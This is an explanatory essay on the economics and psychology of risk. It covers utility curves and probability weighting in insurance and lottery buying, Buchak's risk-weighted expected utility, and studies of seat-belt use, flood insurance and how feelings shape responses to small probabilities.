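The economist Alfred Marshall concluded that maximising utility couldn't explain gambling. In *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948), Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage replied that he should instead have given up the assumption that extra money always matters less as people get richer. People could gamble and still maximise expected utility if extra money mattered less and less over some ranges of wealth and more and more over others. Friedman and Savage drew a utility curve that flattens, then steepens, then flattens again. They interpreted this shape as a effect of social class, with diminishing returns to extra money within a person's present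 class but a large gain from having enough to move up to another.

Suppose, for example, that £20,000 is worth one unit of utility near the homeowner's present wealth. If every pound mattered equally, winning or losing £200,000 would change utility by 10 units. But suppose losing it would lower utility by 16 units, because it would mean poverty, and winning it would raise utility by 15, because it would mean a new way of life. A 1-in-1,000 chance of the loss then lowers expected utility by 0.016 units, the equivalent of losing £320, and the same chance of the win raises it by 0.015 units, the equivalent of gaining £300. The owner would happily pay £250 for an insurance policy and another £250 for a lottery ticket.

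The example works because the owner's wealth is exactly where the curve starts to steepen. Harry Markowitz, in *The Utility of Wealth* (1952), objected that most people's wealth would not be at that point. If the curve were right, someone halfway up the steep stretch would be keen to bet a fortune on a fair coin toss, because winning would add more utility than losing would take away, but hardly anyone wants to do that. People well above the steep stretch would have no interest in lotteries. But Lockwood and colleagues found that Americans with household incomes above $100,000 spend an average of $13 a month on them, not much less than the $17 spent by those with household incomes below $50,000. Markowitz suggested that the position of the bend depends on the wealth people are used to, because they judge gains and losses from that level.

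The size of modern jackpots raises another difficulty. A one-in-300-million chance of $100 million has an expected value of 33 cents. Leaving aside the smaller prizes, a $2 ticket is worth buying only if the average jackpot dollar is worth at least six of the buyer's present dollars. The first few hundred thousand dollars might be worth that much if they would change the buyer's life, but it's hard to believe that the ninetieth million would be. Friedman and Savage's utility curve flattens at the top, so it can't explain why those later millions would be worth so much to the buyer.

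Lockwood and colleagues also tested the idea with a small survey. They offered 200 people a choice between a certain prize and a 50% chance of a bigger one. The gamble was worth slightly less on average. When the prizes were in the hundreds of dollars, 12% chose the gamble. When they were in the hundreds of millions, 2% did, and among people who had bought a lottery ticket in the past year, 6% did. If extra dollars mattered more and more at that scale, the gamble should have become more popular. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that ticket buyers like long odds rather than risk in general.

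### Probability weighting

The other place to look is the probabilities. Probability weighting means treating a probability in a decision as larger or smaller than it is. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, suggested that people give too much weight to low probabilities, and that this may help to make both insurance and gambling attractive. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the idea with the function

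$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where $p$ is the probability, $w(p)$ is the weight it gets in the decision, and $\gamma$ controls how far the two differ. If $\gamma$ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Their median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which produce a curve that rises steeply near 0, runs fairly flat through the middle and rises steeply again near 1. The reasoning behind the shape is that people notice a change in probability most when it starts from impossibility or ends in certainty. Going from no chance of a prize to a 10% chance feels like a bigger improvement than going from 30% to 40%.

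For a 1-in-1,000 chance of a gain, the top of the fraction is $0.001^{0.61} \approx 0.0148$ and the bottom is about 1.023, so the weight is about 0.014. The buyer acts as though the chance of winning were 14 in 1,000. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.0084, or about eight times its probability. These weights are large enough that the homeowner buys both insurance and a lottery ticket.

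Tversky and Kahneman combine the probability weights with a curve for the value of gains and losses, measured from the person's current position. Each extra pound won adds a little less value than the one before, and each extra pound lost hurts a little less. The diminishing pain of losses works against buying insurance, because one huge loss hurts less than many small losses adding up to the same amount, but the weights are large enough to outweigh this effect.

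| How the person decides | Most they would pay to insure against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £200,000 | Most they would pay for a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning £200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | £200 | £200 |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth of £250,000 | £402 | £147 |
| 1992 weights, every pound counted equally | £1,680 | £2,890 |
| 1992 weights and 1992 value curve | £880 | £1,620 |

Tversky and Kahneman also estimated that people feel losses a little over twice as strongly as gains. If the buyer feels the price of the ticket as a loss, the £1,620 falls to about £650, which is still more than three times what the ticket is worth.

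The estimates come from only 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three one-hour sessions, each student chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money, and the researchers used these choices to work out how much cash each gamble was worth to the student. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 1% chance of $400 at $12, both about three times the expected value. The median student would also pay $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400, an expected loss of $4. Of the 25 students, 22 sought risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely.

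Those students might have been careless because they earned the same flat fee whatever they chose. But Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, they on average priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. So people can overweight small chances even when their earnings depend on their answers.

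### Weights at one in a million and beyond

Tversky and Kahneman claim that their curve fits reasonably well only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. House fires and lottery wins are far less likely than 5%, and even the 1-in-1,000 figures in the table extend the curve well beyond the evidence for it. The two warned in 1979, and again in 1992, that people either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them, and that the weights are irregular close to 0 and 1.

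Extending the curve anyway gives a one-in-a-million chance of a gain about 220 times its proper weight, and the same chance of a loss about 70 times. If people sometimes ignore such chances completely, the multiple might also be zero. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether a particular person will overreact or underreact to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Many people decline insurance against rare disasters.

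The curve greatly overpredicts what people would pay for lottery tickets. The 1992 weights and value curve imply that people would pay around $130 for a one-in-300-million chance of $100 million. When Lockwood and colleagues asked their 200 respondents what they would pay for a Mega Millions ticket with a $250 million jackpot, the median answer was $4 and the average about $6.

Their main evidence comes from actual sales between 2010 and 2020. When nobody wins a jackpot, the money rolls over to the next draw, so luck raises and lowers the prize regardless of how keen people are to play. Adding 10 cents to the expected value of the jackpot raised sales by a little under 20%, while doubling the ticket price from $1 to $2 cut sales by only about 40%. Dollar for dollar, buyers responded more than three times as strongly to the jackpot as to the price. If buyers weighted probabilities correctly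 and had diminishing utility, they would care less about a dollar of expected jackpot than about a dollar off the ticket, because the extra jackpot money would come when they were already rich.

In California the second prize also rolls over, but sales barely responded when it grew. The researchers calculate that buyers weight the jackpot at several hundred times its probability (221 times in their main model and 311 in a simpler calculation), so they treat a one-in-300-million chance as roughly one in a million. Buyers seem to give the second prize too little weight, even though it is more likely, with odds of about one in 12 million. The central estimate of that weight is less than half the prize's probability, though the estimate is imprecise.

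None of the standard weighting curves, including the 1992 one, can plausibly do that. The function that does fit gives the best outcome a fixed amount of extra weight if it has any chance at all of happening. But the formula doesn't explain why the best outcome gets that extra weight. Lotteries advertise the jackpot on billboards, while a Californian has to work out the next second prize from the results of the last draw. Buyers may be responding to what they hear about, or to how strongly a prize stirs their feelings, in which case the weight wouldn't depend on probability alone.

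### Hope and peace of mind

A person who buys a lottery ticket on Monday can spend several days imagining what they would do with the money. A Powerball ticket costs $2 and returns about 64 cents on average, so the imagining costs around $1.36, less than most other entertainment. On this account, people who say that tickets usually return nothing overlook the hope, which the buyer paid for and gets whether or not the ticket wins.

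Hope would also explain why buyers care so little about the odds, since people can daydream about winning as long as they have some chance. Lockwood and colleagues point out that someone who gets a fixed amount of pleasure from any real chance of winning will behave exactly as if they overweighted small probabilities, so it's impossible to distinguish the two from sales figures. They therefore surveyed a representative sample of about 2,900 Americans in 2020, asking how much they spent on lotteries, whether they found playing fun, whether they enjoyed thinking about winning, and how well they handled money and probability.

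Both enjoyment and mistakes were associated with higher spending. On their own, measures of mistakes and poor self-control explained 16% of the variation in spending between people. Adding attitudes to risk and the two questions about enjoyment raised that to 36%. The researchers predict that Americans would spend 43% less on lotteries if they had full self-control, correct beliefs about returns and the numerical skills of the best scorers. Underestimating returns is a common mistake that reduces spending. The average person thought lotteries paid back only 29% of what they took in, less than half the true share, so most buyers don't think a ticket is a good investment.

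The 43% is a prediction from correlations, and the researchers warn against reading it as cause and effect. People who already play a lot may also justify the habit by calling it fun, which would make hope look more important than it is. The spending that respondents reported adds up to only $47 billion nationally, a little over half of actual sales.

Another explanation is that people buy lottery tickets because they see no other way out of poverty. *Entertainment Poverty and the Demand for State Lotteries* (2014), a Cornell University study, compared lottery sales with cinema sales to test whether people buy lottery tickets out of desperation or for entertainment. Lottery sales rose with the poverty rate and cinema sales didn't, which the study interprets as strong support for desperation and none for entertainment. That conclusion is too strong, because a cinema trip costs more than a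 lottery ticket and takes up an evening, so poor people could want cheap entertainment without buying more cinema tickets.

Evidence from individuals also fits the desperation explanation poorly. Lockwood and colleagues asked people how their lottery spending would change if their income doubled, and on average they expected it to fall by 1.4%. People whose incomes had recently risen tended to report spending slightly more. If poverty drove people to buy tickets, their spending should fall noticeably as they get richer. However, the answers about doubled income are guesses, and an average could hide a smaller group who are desperate. The top tenth of spenders account for 56% of the lottery spending in the survey.

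People may buy insurance for relief from worry, just as they buy lottery tickets for hope. A textbook chapter, *Risk Attitudes*, argues that risk-averse people would buy cover for the peace of mind even if no law required it, and that people who call insurance a waste because they never claimed should consider whether they would rather have had the loss. The £402 premium in the worked example includes nothing for peace of mind, so a homeowner who would pay £50 a year to stop lying awake should be willing to pay up to £452. Relief could also explain why people choose low deductibles, which diminishing utility can't, if a surprise $1,000 bill upsets them out of proportion to its effect on their finances. But someone who never thinks about floods gets no relief from flood cover.

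### Which accounts justify the purchase

Diminishing utility both explains and justifies buying insurance. If losing the house would hurt the owner more than 1,000 times as much as paying £300, the owner is right to pay, and learning more about probability wouldn't change that. Friedman and Savage's curve would justify buying a lottery ticket in the same way for anyone whose utility had that shape, but there is evidence that people's utility doesn't.

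Tversky and Kahneman offer their theory of probability weighting as a description of how people choose, not as advice. If 1,000 people with the weights and value curve from their 1992 paper each bought one of the 1,000 tickets in a draw, together they could pay £1.6 million for a single prize of £200,000. Someone who discovers that they have been treating a 1 in 1,000 chance as 14 in 1,000 has a reason to reconsider.

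The hope that comes with a lottery ticket and the relief that comes with insurance are real and can be worth the money, but some of that pleasure may depend on a mistake. A ticket is entertainment if the buyer would still enjoy it after understanding the odds. Otherwise, the buyer has paid for a false belief. The same test applies to insurance bought to relieve a fear that is far too large for the risk.

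Lockwood and colleagues attribute about 30% of the extra weight that buyers put on prizes to mistakes, and the rest to hope, fun and other motives that they count as legitimate. On that basis, they estimate that current multi-state lotteries do more good than harm overall, partly by raising money for governments, but may harm heavy spenders. The overall benefit would disappear if the effect of mistakes were about 2.2 times as large as they think. They also cite a poll of leading economists in which 23% thought state lotteries increased social welfare, 28% disagreed and 45% were uncertain or had no opinion.

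A person can also make a justified purchase for a bad reason. A homeowner who pays £300 for fire cover only because they give too much weight to the chance of a fire has still bought something worth up to £402 to them. So people's willingness to pay for insurance doesn't prove that it is worth the price.

### Buchak's defence of caring about the spread

Not everyone accepts that weighting probabilities is a mistake. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a reasonable person can know the probabilities exactly, value money in the ordinary way, and still care about how a gamble spreads its outcomes between bad and good. She adds a third ingredient to probability and utility, a risk function $r$, which measures how much a chance of doing better counts for against a guaranteed minimum. For a gamble with two outcomes, its risk-weighted expected utility is

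$$REU = u(\text{worse}) + r(p)\,\big[u(\text{better}) - u(\text{worse})\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability of the better outcome. The person starts with what they are sure to get and adds the possible improvement, scaled by $r(p)$. If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility.

A cautious person might have $r(p) = p^2$. Suppose that person has the £250,000, faces the 1-in-1,000 risk to the house, and values every pound equally, so diminishing utility plays no part. The chance of keeping the house is 0.999, and $0.999^2$ is about 0.998. The uninsured position is worth £50,000 + 0.998 × £200,000, or £249,600, so insurance is worth up to £400, compared with £402 under logarithmic utility. The same person would pay only 20p for a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning £200,000. But Buchak lets people have different risk functions, so someone who gave extra weight to small chances of a big improvement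 could reasonably buy the ticket too.

Buchak's mathematics closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's, but she treats the weights as part of what a person wants, whereas Tversky and Kahneman use them to describe how people actually choose.

Her view fits a pattern that expected utility theory rules out. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices about the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. In one choice, the first option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The second paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. Most managers (68%) took the certain $25,000. The other choice was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, and 77% preferred the chance of $75,000. More than half the managers made both of these choices.

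The change affected both options equally, so expected utility theorists say it shouldn't have altered anyone's preference. Savage called this the sure-thing principle: if two options give the same result in some event, that event should play no part in choosing between them. Buchak answers that the change took away something valuable, because one option in the first choice guaranteed $25,000 and neither option in the second guaranteed anything.

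Expected utility theorists mainly reply that such a person can't stick to their own plans. If one of these managers learns, before the final choice, that the index will rise by at least 30 points, both problems now offer the same choice between a certain $25,000 and a chance of $75,000. Taking the certain money goes against the manager's preference in the second problem, and gambling goes against their preference in the first. Unlike an expected utility maximiser, they will sometimes want to abandon a plan just because part of it has gone as they knew it might, and they could even pay to avoid free and accurate information.

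Buchak can answer that people should judge a plan as a whole and then keep to it, as they do with many other commitments. Her critics can also describe the outcomes more fully. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $25,000 may feel worse than doing so after a long shot. If so, the two outcomes have different utilities and the managers' choices are consistent. But a theorist who can redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any set of choices consistent, and the theory stops ruling anything out.

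For house insurance, the dispute changes the highest acceptable premium by about £2. It matters much more when marginal utility doesn't diminish. If every life counts equally, for example, the thousandth death in a disaster is as bad as the first. Someone who maximizes expected utility would then pay no more to prevent a small chance of many deaths than to prevent the same expected number of deaths that occur one at a time. A cautious person with Buchak's kind of risk function would pay more.

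## Why many people skip precautions that would pay

Around 1980, about 11% of American drivers wore a seat belt, and even fewer passengers did, according to an estimate cited in Schwalm and Slovic's *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials* (1982). New cars had come with belts since the late 1960s, so most people had one within reach. They also knew that belts worked, and drivers who didn't wear them often spoke of them almost as favourably as drivers who did.

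The argument that extends the reasoning behind everyday road safety to preventing the end of the world assumes that everyday precautions against unlikely harms are reasonable. Much of the argument's appeal comes from how obvious this premise seems, but few drivers in 1980 behaved as if it were obvious.

Seat belts were worth the trouble for most of the people who didn't wear them. In their 1978 paper *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a person's death and one in 100,000 in an injury that disabled someone beyond the day of the accident. If a belt removes a third of the risk of death, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, wearing one on an average trip lowered the risk by about a tenth of a micromort. At today's American value of $14.20 per micromort, that is worth about $1.35, while the two seconds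 it takes to fasten the belt are worth about a cent. Belts were also uncomfortable, but to justify going without one, a driver who made 800 trips a year would have had to dislike them enough to pay over $1,000 a year to avoid them. A few people may have disliked belts that much, but surely not nine in ten.

### What a safe trip teaches a driver

The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein began with the basic learning principle that people tend to repeat actions that bring a reward and gradually drop the others. Drivers nearly always arrive safely with or without a seat belt, so those who leave it off are usually rewarded by avoiding a little effort and discomfort. Wearing it may bring some peace of mind, but Slovic and colleagues call this a pale compensation that is hard to enjoy while driving.

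At one disabling injury per 100,000 trips, about 92% of people who make 800 trips a year will go ten years without one. Each will by then have made 8,000 trips on which a seat belt would have made no visible difference. Safe trips also mislead bad drivers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a driver who goes too fast and follows too closely, but makes trip after trip without mishap and takes this as proof of exceptional skill. Surveys in several countries found that between 75% and 90% of drivers considered themselves better than average.

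A pedestrian who looks both ways will fairly often see a car and wait for it to pass, so looking regularly changes what they do, even though it prevents an injury only a few times in a million crossings. Someone wearing a seat belt sees no sign that it is useful until there is a crash or a sudden stop. This may be why people who would never have stepped into a road without looking were happy to drive without a belt, although the benefit was over 100 times the cost in both cases.

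The psychologists' other explanation is that people can't worry about everything. Lifts fall, dams burst and televisions explode, but anyone who tried to guard against all such events would have no time for anything else. The obvious hazards to ignore are those with probabilities near zero. On this view, drivers never think about a one-in-3.5-million chance of death.

Limited attention is a good reason not to investigate every remote hazard, but a weaker reason not to wear a seat belt. By the late 1970s drivers had heard about seat belts for years, so they had already given the subject some attention, and fastening a belt out of habit takes hardly any more attention.

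Slovic and colleagues also suggest that motorists, who think about one trip, and safety officials, who think about millions of drivers, are each partly right. But if the benefit of seat belts outweighs the bother for the whole country, it also does for one driver on one trip, unless that driver dislikes wearing one far more than the official assumes.

### Telling people the lifetime odds

If single car trips seem too safe to worry about, describing many of them at once might help. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years. Over that many trips, the chance of dying in a crash is about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

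Slovic and colleagues tried these figures on 79 people, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. They randomly assigned people to see the odds for either a single trip or a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear belts more, while 10% of the single-trip group thought the information would change how often they wore one. Support for a law requiring either belts or air bags was 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the single-trip group.

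However, each group also read a short argument. The single-trip version said that wearing belts was "just not necessary" and that the effort was unlikely to be rewarded, while the lifetime version called belts "quite important" and said the effort probably would be rewarded. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the odds from the effect of being told what to conclude. It also measured what people expected to do, moments after reading the argument, and the researchers doubted that a change of attitude would last through many more safe trips.

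The lifetime figures are also a little one-sided. They leave out the roughly 22 hours a driver spends fastening a belt 40,000 times, and the fact that a belt would remove only part of the 33% risk. If belts prevented a third of disabling injuries, the lifetime chance would fall to about 23%. Because the time spent adds up along with the benefit, the lifetime odds give a driver no new reason to buckle up, and can only correct the mistake of treating the single-trip risk as zero.

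Schwalm and Slovic later tested whether telling people their lifetime odds would change their behaviour. They recruited 285 people aged 18 to 23 and randomly divided them into eight groups. Four groups saw or heard versions of an announcement in which a wry voice tells three drivers that they will each make more than 45,000 trips and that one person in three will be seriously injured. A fifth group got all four versions, then telephoned 16 times over the next month to hear the message again, for $2 a call. Another group watched crash survivors praise seat belts without mentioning the odds, another watched a film about drunk driving, and the last saw nothing. A man posing as a parking attendant secretly noted who was wearing a seat belt when they arrived and left, on the first visit and again a month later.

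In the group that made the telephone calls, 31% said they now wore belts more often and 3% said less often, compared with 6% and 8% in the group that saw nothing. Based on these self-reports, the message seemed to have worked.

In the parking attendant's notes, however, belt use doubled across the whole experiment, from 14.4% on first arrival to 28.5% on final departure. It rose most in the group that saw no message, from 6% to 30%, or from about two people to about ten. Schwalm and Slovic suggest that the volunteers may have realised what the attendant was doing, or that the questions about belts may have made them think about the risk. Most of the increase came by the time people drove away from the first session.

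The trial gives no good evidence that knowing the lifetime odds made anyone more likely to buckle up, even though 87% of people in the four announcement groups correctly recalled the one-in-three figure. With only about 35 people in each group, however, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

Slovic seems to have been undecided about the result. In September 1985, *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) cited the trial as a sign that such messages can increase actual belt use. The following month, *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (Allman, 1985) quoted him as calling the effort "one more flop". The second verdict is closer to the evidence, although Allman overstates the failure by reporting that belt use didn't increase at all.

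### Insuring against likely losses

The idea that people ignore small probabilities came partly from research on insurance. In one experiment, players ran an imaginary farm and could insure it against five natural hazards. The rarest had a 0.2% chance of causing a loss of $247,500, in which case the player would lose the farm. The most common had a 25% chance of causing a loss of $1,980. Each hazard had an expected loss of $495, and each policy cost $500.

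Only 33% of players insured against losing the farm, while 73% insured against the smallest and most likely loss, $1,980. Diminishing utility would make the policy against losing the farm by far the best buy, because a player could easily absorb a loss of $1,980.

Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) discuss two explanations in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*. One is that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so losing the farm feels much less than 125 times as bad as losing $1,980. The other is that people refuse to protect themselves against losses less likely than some threshold. The later paper on seat belts adds that people think of insurance as an investment and like policies that are likely to pay out.

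Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the pattern, and Theil reviewed their attempts in *To Insure or not to Insure* (2000). Slovic's team had also found it in a simpler game, in which players imagined drawing balls from urns and losing points if a ball was blue. But when other researchers asked about losses of money instead of points, people preferred to insure against the rare, large ones. Another team found that same preference when it asked about each risk separately, but no clear preference when it presented the risks together. Theil then gave 118 students in Vienna a set of choices that stated losses in money and probabilities as losses per thousand, and found the opposite of the farm result.

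| Chance of the loss | Insured in the farm game | Preferred insurance in Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | 60% |
| 0.2% | 33% | – |
| 0.5% | – | 59% |
| 1% | 45% | 57% |
| 5% | 52% | 42% |
| 10% | 49% | 37% |
| 25% | 73% | 28% |

Theil concludes that the original preference was an artefact of the unusual urns and points. That may be right about the urn game, but it doesn't obviously explain the farm game, where the losses were in dollars. The Vienna experiment also differed from the earlier ones in several ways, including country and language, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Still, the preference for insuring against likely losses can reverse even when people stand to lose real money they have earned, so it clearly isn't a general law.

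There is better evidence that people disagree sharply about rare losses. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. At most probabilities, the average bid was close to the expected loss. When the chance of loss was 1%, the lowest tested, some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss. A similar split appeared when the researchers raised the loss to $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds. The researchers note that this matches evidence from outside the laboratory, where people seem either to dismiss rare hazards or to worry too much about them.

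In the experiment in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, many people would pay nothing to insure against a very unlikely loss of a large sum, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Larger stakes therefore don't seem to remove this split. When the experimenters left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more.

An average can hide differences in how people respond to a small risk. Suppose half of a group would pay nothing to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40, and the other half would pay up to 80 cents. The average is 40 cents, exactly the expected loss, but 40 cents is nobody's limit. A single probability weighting curve has the same problem. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) points out that the usual curves imply people will insure fully against any sufficiently unlikely loss,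 even at a bad price, whereas people tend to ignore extremely unlikely events.

Some people get these choices right. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* describes a web experiment on hurricane insurance in which participants knew the probability and size of the loss and knew that neither would change. About 63% of them made choices consistent with expected utility theory over several periods. They may have followed some other rule, but the result suggests that people do better when they are told the odds and told that the odds are stable, information that homeowners rarely have.

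### Turning down cheap flood cover

The US government created the National Flood Insurance Program partly to move the cost of floods from taxpayers in general to people who live on flood plains. It subsidised premiums heavily, in some cases by 90%, but relatively few people bought policies. If the full premium were one and a half times the expected claims, a customer with a 90% subsidy would pay 15 cents for every dollar they could expect to receive. The usual complaint that insurance customers pay in more than they get back therefore can't explain why so few people bought policies.

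In surveys that Slovic and colleagues describe, most homeowners said they expected no government aid after a flood, and most seemed not to have considered how they would recover. Many didn't know that they could buy flood insurance, or had wrong ideas about its terms and about the probability of damage.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, make refusal look more sensible by supposing that people maximise expected utility but need time and effort to find out how likely a rare disaster is. If fire cover is worth £402 a year to a homeowner, buying a £300 policy gains them £102. If finding out the risk and comparing policies took six hours, at £18 an hour the search would cost £108, more than the first year's gain. A homeowner who expects to learn that a fire is very unlikely might reasonably never start looking.

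This explanation works less well for people who stay in one house for decades, because they only have to do most of the research once. It also can't account for the many people who buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and then gradually give it up, a pattern Slovic and colleagues mention in their 1980 paper. Memories of the damage fade faster than the long-term danger does.

Buying fire insurance may not be much evidence of foresight either. In 1972 George Bernstein, then head of the Federal Insurance Administration, told a Senate subcommittee that most owners had bought it only after banks and other lenders began to insist on it. He was promoting a flood programme and had an interest in stricter rules, but if he was right, fire insurance is common partly because mortgage lenders require it.

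The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs the national flood insurance programme, has put the share of American homeowners with flood insurance at about 4%. Many of the others live where floods are unlikely, so the figure doesn't show how many of them are making a mistake by not buying it.

Researchers have also tried the lifetime approach with floods. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any one year but a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, suggest that presenting the odds this way could get more people to buy flood insurance. For a homeowner with a 25-year mortgage, the 25-year figure also covers the full length of the loan.

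### Odds people read and odds people live with

Most drivers never see a figure for the risk of a trip, so they must judge it from their own trips and from what they hear. But people in many experiments read the exact probability before they choose. This difference matters a great deal for rare events.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared choices made from a description of the odds with choices made from experience. In one problem, students chose between losing 3 units for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is like an insurance premium priced slightly below the expected loss of 3.2. Some students read a description of the two options. Others saw two unlabelled buttons, pressed each as often as they liked to see what it produced, and then made one choice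 that counted. Of the students who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned from the buttons.

The students who pressed buttons typically drew only about 15 outcomes in all, or seven or eight from each button. If each press has a 10% chance of showing a large loss, someone who presses seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, which would make the risky button look safe.

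Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig later combined data from more than 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018). They confirmed the gap, though its size depended on the kind of choice, and found that small samples were its biggest cause. The gap shrank but didn't vanish when people had seen a representative sample, so people may also treat a probability differently when they learn it from experience.

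The same reasoning applies far more strongly to driving, because fatal crashes are much rarer. Most drivers never have one, and those killed in one can't learn from it, so drivers can't judge the risk from their own experience. This also helps explain how people can overweight small chances when an experimenter states them, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, yet ignore smaller ones when they drive to work.

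Experience doesn't explain everything, though. In the 1993 experiment, the people who bid far too much for insurance kept doing so after many rounds, even though most rounds passed without a loss and experience alone should have made them more relaxed.

### How wearing a belt became normal

By the early 1970s American officials had tried television advertising, and a careful study of one campaign found no effect on seat belt use. Car makers then had to fit a device that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Nearly 30% of drivers named it among the features they liked least in their new car, and Congress abolished the requirement. It also abolished the continuous buzzer that came next. The remaining reminder lasted four to eight seconds, and some owners disconnected it.

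Seat belt laws were also unpopular. Before hearing any message, most of the young volunteers in Schwalm and Slovic's trial were neutral about or opposed to fines for not wearing a belt and similar rules, and nearly a third were strongly opposed. A month of thinking about lifetime risk made them, if anything, slightly less supportive of fines. Slovic came to support compulsory belt use, and by 1985 New York and several other states required it.

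Seat belt use rose soon after laws began to require it. In surveys by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, about 14% of American drivers wore belts in 1984 and about 42% did in 1987. In the agency's 2024 survey, about 91% of front-seat occupants wore them. In Britain, belt use in front seats jumped from around 40% to over 90% when it became compulsory in 1983. More comfortable belts and louder warnings probably contributed to the slow American rise, but they can't explain the British jump, which happened within weeks.

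People buckle up out of habit even when no police officer is watching, but the habit can be specific to the setting. New York exempts taxi passengers from its belt law, and in a city survey only 38% of them said they were using the belt, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why People Buckle Up in Cars, But Not in Cabs*. Taxi trips are often short and slow, so some passengers may have decided the belt wasn't worth fastening. Others presumably weren't in the habit of wearing one in a cab.

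Some people do seem to adjust their belt use to the risk. Researchers recorded over 100,000 trips in 100 cars during one year. Drivers who wore belts only some of the time wore them on more than 80% of fast trips on interstate highways but only about half of trips on slower roads. Consistent users wore them on 98% of all trips, so their use could hardly vary with the risk. The same article describes a survey of 277 Turkish students in which belief in the effectiveness of belts was unrelated to how often they said they wore one.

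### Whether the feeling came before the law

Many people now feel that it would be foolish to leave a seat belt off, and the argument from everyday precautions relies on feelings like this one. This feeling has grown stronger even though driving has become safer. American roads had 3.31 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1976 and have around 1.2 now. A belt therefore prevents less harm per mile than it used to, yet the share of people who wear one is about eight times as large. If people's sense of what is reasonable followed the stakes multiplied by the risk reduction, they would have been keener on belts in 1980 than they are today.

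People often fail to do things they consider sensible, such as flossing, so the drivers of 1980 may have been lazy rather than unconvinced. Non-users spoke well of belts in surveys. After reading both sets of odds and both arguments, 80% of the volunteers in Oregon found the case for wearing belts more convincing. The judgement that belts are sensible may well be older than the laws, even if the behaviour isn't. But speaking well of belts is easy, and it's hard to know how firmly people believed something that they ignored several times a day.

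New Hampshire is a partial test, as the only American state that doesn't require adults to wear seat belts. Roughly seven in ten people there have worn them in recent surveys. That is well below the national rate but many times the 1980 rate, so people can evidently keep up the practice without a legal threat. But they have also grown up among neighbours who buckle up, in cars that chime at anyone who doesn't, and many regularly drive in states where belts are compulsory.

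None of this makes belts a bad idea. The officials who pressed for belt laws were considering how many lives they would save, and on the figures for an average trip they were right. So people's confidence in belts may partly come from somebody else's calculation, which reached them through laws, parents and warning chimes. Anyone who cites that calculation to defend wearing a belt can't also cite the popularity of belts as separate evidence that such calculations are the right way to decide. Looking both ways before crossing the road is a better example, because Britain has no fine for forgetting to look and people did it long before anyone put a price on a micromort. But most of them learned it as children, before they could judge whether it was worth the time.

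## What picturing the outcome does

A traveller may dread a flight and give no thought to the drive to the airport. Habit and law don't explain this difference. One explanation is that people respond to what they can picture. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) gives feelings a much larger part in risky choices than expected utility theory does. Dread may not depend much on the odds, because a mental image of a car hitting a pedestrian looks the same whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

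### Kisses, holidays and electric shocks

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether emotion weakens people's response to probability. In one experiment, 40 students chose between $50 in cash and a kiss from their favourite film star. Among those certain to get their choice, 70% preferred the cash, but among those with only a 1% chance of getting it, 65% preferred the kiss.

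Expected utility theory can't explain this difference. If the cash has more utility than the kiss, a 1% chance of the cash also has more expected utility than a 1% chance of the kiss. The usual probability-weighting curve can't explain it either, because it gives both 1% chances the same weight. Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that the weight depends on how strongly people feel about the outcome. Even a slim chance of the kiss lets people daydream about it, and a better chance may not improve the daydream much.

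In two other experiments, students put a price on a chance of something good or on avoiding a chance of something bad.

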